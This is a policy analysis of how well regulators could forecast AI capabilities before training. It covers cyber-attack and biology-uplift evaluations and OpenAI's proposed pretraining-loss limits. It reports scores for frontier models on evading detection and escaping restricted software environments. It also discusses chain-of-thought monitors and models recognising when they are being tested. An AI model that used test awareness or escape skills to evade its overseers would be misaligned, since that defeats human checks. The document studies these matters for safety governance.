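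Ball compares models by computing power, and his claim and Epoch AI's can both be right. Suppose a cyber score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and leading developers have historically taken two years to make such an increase. The score then rises 5 points a year. If a developer makes the whole increase in six months, its new model gains 10 points, when the date trend predicts 2.5. The model is 18 months ahead of the date trend but exactly on the computing-power trend. Comparing by computing power is more useful for licensing, because an applicant would have to state how much it plans to use. But outsiders can't check Ball's claim without knowing how much computing power went into training Mythos Preview and its predecessors.

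The evidence supports a real trend break in exploit development, but it is uncertain whether cyber skills in general show one. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is 3 months ahead, and AISI's task lengths point the same way. The two sources are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tests.

### What people had predicted

For years, people had expected models to become good at hacking. Ball says this is why the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he helped to write, covered the subject. A licensing authority can learn the direction of progress from such a forecast, but not whether the next training run will produce a model that can finish a 32-step attack. None of the five analyses cites a numerical forecast, made before training, of Mythos Preview's score on a cyber test.

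A forecaster would have had evidence besides Opus 4.6's 28 steps. Anthropic reports that the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, which shows that it already had the skill in a weak form.

AISI also increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, forecasts of general ability would help somewhat in predicting cyber skills, and a developer could produce a dangerous model unintentionally. Anthropic attributes the faster progress it measured to specific research advances by its staff, which it has not described publicly. A regulator reviewing the training plan would have needed to know about those advances and guess their effect to predict that progress.

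### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further a few months later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into levels, and it requires safeguards during development for models at the highest level, Critical. A model reaches that level in cyber security if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

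After several days of testing Astra, which it had already trained, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at that level. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High at most.

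How GPT-6 Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, varies by skill. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
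| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, elite | 0 | 0 |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Breaking out of restricted software environments | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 69% | 99% |

Success on long attack scenarios more than doubled, while the ability to avoid detection hardly changed. A single forecast of "cyber capability" would not have shown this difference. Irregular had also sorted its attacks on real systems by expected difficulty, but both models did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Expert judgement of difficulty was a poor predictor of what these models could do, except at the highest difficulty level.

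Scores on the long scenarios count only complete successes and can be compared across developers. Epoch AI lists 0 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 17 for Claude Opus 4.8, 29 for Mythos Preview and 37 for its successor, Mythos 5. Astra's 59 per cent is the highest score so far, but several earlier models also scored above zero. Neither OpenAI nor Irregular estimated how far Astra was above or below a trend, so their results are evidence that it crossed a danger threshold but don't show whether it broke the trend.

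Astra scored 100 per cent on one public benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI thinks Astra's training may have inflated the result, because in one task the model recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. The company therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, puts the model's score on this test at 39 per cent. OpenAI reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

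The Critical designation rests heavily on expert-led tests, in which specialists supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and the model adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also succeeded against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, however, saw no success against fully hardened targets. Both results could be correct if the companies used different targets or defined "hardened" differently, but a regulator would need to define the word before using it in a danger threshold.

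### Trend breaks and danger lines

A trend break is a result further above the earlier trend than the trend's margin of error explains. It makes a forecast wrong even if the forecaster extended the trend correctly. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a regulator relying on the earlier trend would have expected a model as good at cyber attacks as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, seven months after it appeared, and safeguards planned for that date would have come too late. Given the estimate's uncertainty interval, the expected date could be anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027.

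A model can be exactly on trend and still cross a danger line, the level of ability at which serious harm becomes possible. Epoch AI and the analyst both estimated that GPT-5.5 was only slightly ahead of trend, yet it finished the same 32-step attack as Mythos Preview. A regulator that watched only for unusual jumps might have ignored GPT-5.5. It could also raise a false alarm about a model that is far above trend on a skill that is still too weak to do damage.

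A regulator needs to allow for error in its forecasts to avoid the first kind of surprise. Avoiding the second requires someone to decide in advance which test result corresponds to serious harm and estimate when the trend will reach it. This is harder because the tests keep becoming too easy. OpenAI has retired the ones it used to identify the High level because its models now do too well on them, so a threshold set on those tests could not separate Astra from weaker models.

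OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but much of Astra's development was over before the company discovered that the model might be Critical. To have the right protections in place from the start, OpenAI would have needed to forecast the model's capabilities or assume it would be Critical.

Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend also affects how long the world has to prepare for similar models that nobody controls. AISI later found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tests. If Mythos Preview was on trend and that gap holds, a downloadable model would match it between August and November 2026. If it was 7 months ahead and open models keep to the old trend, that would happen between March and June 2027.

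## The record in help with biological weapons

Help with biological weapons is harder to measure than cyber skills because a person has to do the laboratory work. How much a model helps also depends on the user, so a trial needs human participants and a finished model, and it can last months. Much of the evidence about new models therefore comes from tests of biological knowledge, which take hours.

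### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff supplied goals and materials but no instructions.

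Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 per cent) of the 76 who had only the internet. Chance could easily produce this difference. If two fewer people in the internet group had succeeded, the success rate in the group with models would have been 1.3 times that of the internet group instead of slightly lower.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they added after the trial. They estimate that access to models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28 per cent would complete it with models, and the interval implies a range of 15 to 52 per cent.

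This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to complete such a task. The models could still have had any effect from slightly hindering people to more than doubling their chances. If the models had doubled people's chances of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent nine times out of ten would take about 350 people in each group.

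Small gains could also multiply over a long project. If three tasks were independent and a model made success at each 1.42 times as likely, it would make success at all three 2.9 times as likely. The trial shows no sign of this, since the estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). But a real weapons project would have more stages, including obtaining the materials and equipment that staff provided in the trial.

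The models' advantage was clearer in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the model group than in the internet group completed the step. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. As with the 32-step cyber attack, counting only complete successes would have hidden most of this advantage.

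### High test scores and weak laboratory results

On written tests, models of the same generation looked far more dangerous. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. They describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high as without them.

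The table sets some of their results beside the laboratory trial.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58% | 53% | Not reported |
| Laboratory trial, all three core tasks | 7% | 5% | Not tested |

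The models gave no advantage on the long problem, perhaps because the participants already had the most important paper. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding and explaining published knowledge. The result on the long problem is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

Models can score highly on tests and still give novices little help in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions with the right terms and relevant facts, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Even on computer-based tests, novices often did worse than the models they were using. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using models scored 25 per cent. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial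 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Errors also compound over a long experiment, as they do over the steps of a cyber attack. A novice who relies on a model that is right 80 per cent of the time has only an 11 per cent chance of making ten independent decisions without an error, and after a failure may not know which decision was wrong.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found evidence of such errors in the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong ones and used them. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their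 last attempt, and 12 people completed the task.

The success rate in the practical work could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent that the original count implies. If a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But lack of hands-on skill was evidently not the only obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

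Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

Tests closer to laboratory practice suggest that the newest models still have weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments and asked them to choose the next one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to use it. An experienced biologist might be able to supply those hints, though a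 novice could not. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and a choice that differs from the laboratory's is not necessarily bad.

### What forecasters expected

The laboratory trial is also a rare test of whether people can predict uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's result before it was known. The group included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

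| Group | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. The virologists knew the most about the work but were the furthest off, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it is for a beginner. These forecasters had two advantages that a licensing authority would lack, since they knew the trial's design and the models mostly existed already.

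After learning the result, forecasters expected 7 per cent of the model group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. I think they may have revised their forecasts too far. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and it provides no direct evidence about later models. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent, but even if the true rate were exactly 7 per cent, a repeat with 77 people would produce a figure in that range less than one time in five.

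### Decisions made before the evidence arrived

Developers had to choose safeguards without waiting for a laboratory trial. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters for weapons questions and better security against theft. It did so because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. Zhang and colleagues report that one factor in the decision was a trial in which the model improved people's plans for acquiring biological weapons.

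OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology, the level for systems that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

Hong and colleagues published their results about nine months after Anthropic's decision and seven months after OpenAI's. Participants in their trial could use Opus 4, so the results are directly relevant to Anthropic's case. But the trial neither proved uplift nor ruled out a doubling, so the decision would still have depended on which of the two the company required.

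Anthropic later gave a lower assessment of its 2025 models. In September 2026 it said Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The precaution may still have been necessary, because the 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from making known weapons. The company has since restricted a wider range of biology questions for its newer models.

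By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was using separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether the model has crossed the threshold for known weapons. But it applies the safeguards required for models that have, because Mythos Preview gives specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time.

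The novel-weapons threshold concerns help to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, in making weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it, for two main reasons:

- **Expert reviewers** found the model good at combining published knowledge but weak where a task needed a new approach. It tended to make plans too complicated and was poor at separating feasible ideas from infeasible ones.
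- **A trial with biology PhD graduates** asked them to construct catastrophic scenarios. Neither the participants nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones.

However, the model nearly matched leading specialists at designing biological sequences, which could help a team that already has expertise. This decision has more direct evidence behind it than the one on known weapons, but it still depends on judging whether flaws in a written plan would stop a real project.

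Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on what "significantly help" means. Anthropic acknowledges that many models already meet a literal reading of the novel-weapons definition because they make skilled teams more productive. It interpreted the threshold as requiring a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated version of this threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve developers' safety policies and found that thresholds were often similarly vague, using words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

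Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Suppose novices would score 10 points with those tools, 20 with last year's models and 25 with a new one. The new model's uplift would be 2.5-fold by Anthropic's method but 1.25-fold compared with last year's models. The larger figure measures the total change in risk since 2023, and the smaller one measures what releasing the new model would add. A regulator would need to specify which it wanted.

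### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Human trials are too slow to repeat for every model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores instead. They define the uplift ratio U as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and suggest a formula of this kind:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

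Each B is a new model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers would estimate from past human trials. Developers would then run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the formula predicted a worrying result. Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the formula to data.

There is very little to fit it to. They found nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, and only five of these gave uplift ratios.

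| Organisation and task | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, plans for acquiring weapons, earlier trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.1 |
| Anthropic, plans for acquiring weapons, later trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.5, Sonnet 4 1.7, Opus 4 2.5 |
| Anthropic, virus reconstruction task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.32, Opus 4 1.82, Opus 4.5 1.97 |
| OpenAI, research tasks for creating a threat | GPT-4 1.15 |
| RAND, attack planning | 0.94 |

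Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another on the same kind of task. That gap is larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Sonnet 4, in the later trial, so variation between trials could hide differences between models.

The virus reconstruction task has results for three models in one series. If they had scored 40, 50 and 60 per cent on a benchmark (invented figures), and a new model scored 80, a straight line fitted to the results would predict an uplift of 2.7. But with only three points, the 95 per cent prediction interval would run from below zero, which is impossible, to about 7. That range includes both no uplift and the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Adding benchmarks wouldn't help, because a formula with a constant and two benchmarks would fit any three results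 perfectly, whether or not it could predict a fourth.

More trials would narrow the interval, but only if the relationship between test scores and uplift stayed the same. The errors Rodriguez and colleagues found show how that relationship could change. If wrong advice at one stage stops most novices, a model can improve on many benchmarks without increasing uplift much. Uplift could then rise sharply once a model gets that stage right, even if its average benchmark score hardly changes. New tools could have a similar effect by doing work that novices do badly.

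Extrapolation also fails when benchmarks become too easy, as many of Anthropic's already are for Mythos Preview. If two later models both scored 98 per cent, the formula would predict the same uplift for each, even though one might be much more useful in a laboratory.

Researchers also can't ask participants to make a real weapon, so the formula would predict performance on a safer substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on another. In an example, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which leaves about 94 per cent of the variation unexplained.

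To decide before training, a regulator would first have to forecast the planned model's benchmark scores, which adds another source of error. The formula is better suited to small updates of existing models, whose scores are known and lie within the range already tested. To build the formula, researchers would need to repeat one trial design across several generations of models, with similar participants and the same comparison group. They would learn more from each participant by recording each step, as Hong and colleagues did, than by counting only those who finish.

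## OpenAI's published loss figures and its proposal for limits based on loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better.

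Pachocki gives the figures as log-perplexity, another name for loss. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training text. The last column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Loss | Model | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
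| Below 0.8 | Not named | "Transformative" abilities in cyber security and mathematics | Over 45% |
| About 0.76 | Not named | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name | 50 to 51% |

These differences look small because they are averages per token, but their effect compounds over longer passages. On a typical 100-token passage, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

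### Abilities matched to losses afterwards

Pachocki matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had built the models. He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, commented that nobody had predicted where each ability would fall on the chart.

Release date would fit the same list of abilities about as well as loss does, because later models are better at nearly everything. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that mathematical ability jumped but asks how much of the jump came from the lower loss. Post-training and the amount of computation models use when answering also changed between these models, and the post does not separate their effects.

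OpenAI's models were gaining serious cyber skills before their loss fell to 0.8, so the boundary there is less sharp than it looks in the table. A comparison by Microsoft puts the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model (the model before post-training) at around 0.82. Sol succeeded at 27 per cent of the long attack scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra later succeeded at 59 per cent of them.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and solutions began arriving one after another once it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. But steady improvement on the separate steps of a proof could also produce a sudden run of successes, because solving an open problem is close to an all-or-nothing test. Pachocki does not say how many problems OpenAI tried or how close the previous model came, so outsiders can't tell whether the underlying ability jumped or improved steadily.

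### The steep fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

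Before the bend, the loss fell unevenly. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls over that whole period. Mowshowitz points out that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Part of the recent fall therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached.

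The later models went well beyond that level. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pretraining is still improving. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He does not say how much computing power each model used, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

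Someone who extended the old trend in February 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.02 by November. It fell by about 0.12 on the fitted line. OpenAI may have been less surprised, since it can forecast a model's loss from small training runs, as it did for GPT-4. A regulator with only the published series could not have predicted that the trend would steepen.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. A small sample probably wouldn't produce the bend by itself, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually easy sample would help all of them. A change in the training data is a more plausible cause. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on much more code resembling the company's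 own, their loss on this sample would fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI could let others check this by publishing the same models' losses on other kinds of text, such as scientific papers and ordinary prose.

### The case for a shared limit

Pachocki's argument for limits starts from the view that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, while post-training and prompting draw them out. If so, surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and loss is the natural way to track that improvement. Benchmarks track it poorly over long periods because models outgrow them. Most of the tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 had become too easy by the time of GPT-4.

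Loss also has an advantage over computing power, the measure many existing rules use. A more efficient training method lets a developer build a stronger model with the same computing power, and a limit on computing power would not account for the improvement. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers loss to computing power alone, but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

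The urgency comes from AI's growing role in pretraining research. Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes a loop in which better models produce better ideas for lowering the loss, and those ideas lead to better models. After the flood of advances in mathematics, Pachocki thinks a similar one in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. At the rate since February 2026, a developer would lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

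He therefore proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He also wants developers to agree by then on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the arguments that they are safe.

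The proposal still lacks key details. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to the business news site PYMNTS. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### Stopping without knowing what comes next

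Using loss to set a danger threshold is in tension with admitting that nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss. This weakens the proposal less than it might seem, because a limit and a licence need different evidence.

The case for a limit needs only two claims: that models tend to become more powerful as their loss falls, and that nobody can say which abilities will appear as it falls further. That uncertainty is a reason to stop. Developers could continue once they could reliably see what a model was doing and why. This condition does not require them to predict an unexpected ability, but it would give them a chance to catch one before it caused harm. The protection is weaker against deliberate misuse, and it disappears if someone steals the model and runs it without the monitors.

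A licence would require the much stronger claim that a model with the planned loss will lack certain dangerous abilities. If a developer applies to train a model and correctly predicts a loss of 0.74, the authority can see from the published series that this is lower than the loss at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems. It cannot tell from the series whether the model could break into a well-defended network or help someone grow a virus. In controlled experiments, some abilities do seem to appear only once loss falls to a certain level, but researchers found those thresholds by testing finished models and checkpoints.

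The same ignorance makes it hard to say where a limit should go. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress to a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but shows no calculation, and the next dangerous ability could appear at 0.75 or not until 0.60. His forecast is also too vague to be proven wrong, since some impressive new ability will almost certainly appear around that range. OpenAI could make it testable by publishing probabilities for specific tasks before it trains a model in that range.

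### Gains that loss misses

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its pretraining loss. A limit based on loss could therefore miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own figures as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed after GPT-4 not to go below a loss of 0.88, for example, OpenAI could apparently still have built GPT-5.2.

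During that flat stretch, in July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. An authority watching only the loss would have had little warning. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have about the same loss, but GPT-5.5 could finish AISI's 32-step attack. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 more than a year before any model was known to have finished that attack.

Pachocki could reply that many of these abilities were already latent in GPT-4 and that OpenAI took three years to draw them out. OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-4's base model today's post-training and tools. If the resulting model performed nearly as well as GPT-5.2, loss would be a fair measure of a model's potential. Even then, an authority that approved the original training run would also have been approving any abilities people later learned to draw out of the model.

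A limit on loss would also give a company that had reached it a strong incentive to spend more on post-training, tools and longer reasoning, which the limit would not restrict. The company might also move work from one stage of training to another. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between stages, and Meta has already ended a pretraining run with practice questions in mathematics. Developers would have to agree on when in training to measure the loss, and test the finished system as well.

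The 2025 argument that rules based on pretraining were becoming less effective therefore seems partly right. It describes the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 well, but in 2026 pretraining again became a major source of improvement at OpenAI.

### Comparing one developer with another

Microsoft made the first direct comparison within a day or so. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 also reported. The comparison works because Microsoft had access to the data and uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this a special case. He suggested that developers might need other evaluation data and might have to report bits per byte instead:

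bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, about one character of code, so its size does not depend on how a developer splits the text into tokens. If one model has a loss of 0.80 per token with tokens averaging 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 0.60 per token with tokens averaging 3 bytes, both score 0.29 bits per byte. They predict the text equally well, even though the second model's loss per token is a quarter lower.

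The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens held 5 per cent more code on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The chart would then understate progress after GPT-4.

Measuring loss in bits per byte would not remove the effect of different training data. A developer that trains its models on a lot of code will do well on OpenAI's sample, even if those models are weaker elsewhere. Pachocki similarly says that the loss of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on code is a poor guide to their general ability because of what they were trained on. The sample is even less informative about biology, since a model could learn far more virology without getting noticeably better at predicting OpenAI's code.

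A binding limit would also give developers approaching it a reason to keep their measured loss high, whereas they now try to make it as low as possible. A developer could leave out training text that resembles the evaluation data and lose little of the ability it cared about. An authority could make this harder by doing its own measurements on several secret collections of text.

Microsoft and OpenAI could use MAI-2 Base to test whether models with the same loss have similar abilities. They would give it and GPT-5.6 Sol's base model the same post-training, then compare their scores on cyber and biology tests. If the scores were about equal, an authority could have more confidence in comparing developers by loss. If they differed widely, a common loss limit would allow one company's models to have more dangerous abilities than the other's.

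### The unknown floor

Pachocki says OpenAI does not know what loss a perfect predictor would have on its evaluation data. He expects that as models approach this floor, their loss will fall more slowly and each small drop will bring a larger gain in ability.

The table shows why the floor matters for setting a limit. It uses the refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, in which the loss above the floor falls roughly as computing power raised to −0.18. They fitted the law to other models and text, so the results are only illustrative.

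| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor at 0.76 | Loss above the floor at 0.70 | Extra computing power needed to get from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2 times |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 14 times |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 80 times |

A fall of 0.06 in loss is a modest step that a developer could make in one generation if the floor is low, but it would be an enormous one if the floor is 0.65. Limits set at equal intervals of loss could therefore allow a much bigger increase in ability at each stage than at the one before. Small errors in measuring or forecasting the loss would also matter more, because an error of 0.02 would be a large share of the remaining distance to the floor.

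### Replies and the statement of 30 November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed it, and considers loss a natural measure to track and set limits on under many possible schemes for pacing AI development. Her analysis with Denain and Cunningham uses the losses OpenAI published, so it does not verify them. Microsoft's figure is also self-reported and covers one model.

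On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the proposal in a statement for OpenAI. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they should have to show that they can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman call loss OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and say developers should use it alongside other evaluations. The statement does not include a number for the first threshold.

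Loss is an awkward measure for a limit defined relative to people. No one's job is to predict the next token of a company's code, and Pachocki says that loss does not correspond directly to a task people care about. To turn "too far beyond human intelligence" into a figure such as 0.70, someone would have to compare models with people on real tasks and then relate the results to loss. The statement says that applying the standards will take some judgement.

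At the end of November, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their own losses. He thinks the figures would be useful even if nobody could compare them across companies, because each series would show whether that developer was speeding up. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability, but he complains that it has not named a specific alternative. Anthropic may also have stayed silent for legal reasons. It had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, and if it published a new technical measure, people could ask why the documents for investors had left it out. Nathan Calvin, another commentator, suspects that an unredacted METR report on Anthropic already contains equivalent figures, but says he has no inside information.

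## Proposals for approval before training and what they assume

On 30 November, the day OpenAI expanded on its proposed limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of a law that could block a training run. Researchers have proposed approval before training since at least 2023, and their proposals differ in how much they depend on prediction. A regulator needs a forecast to refuse a licence because the model would be too dangerous, but not to refuse one because the company's computers are badly protected.

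### Licences based on the developer's precautions

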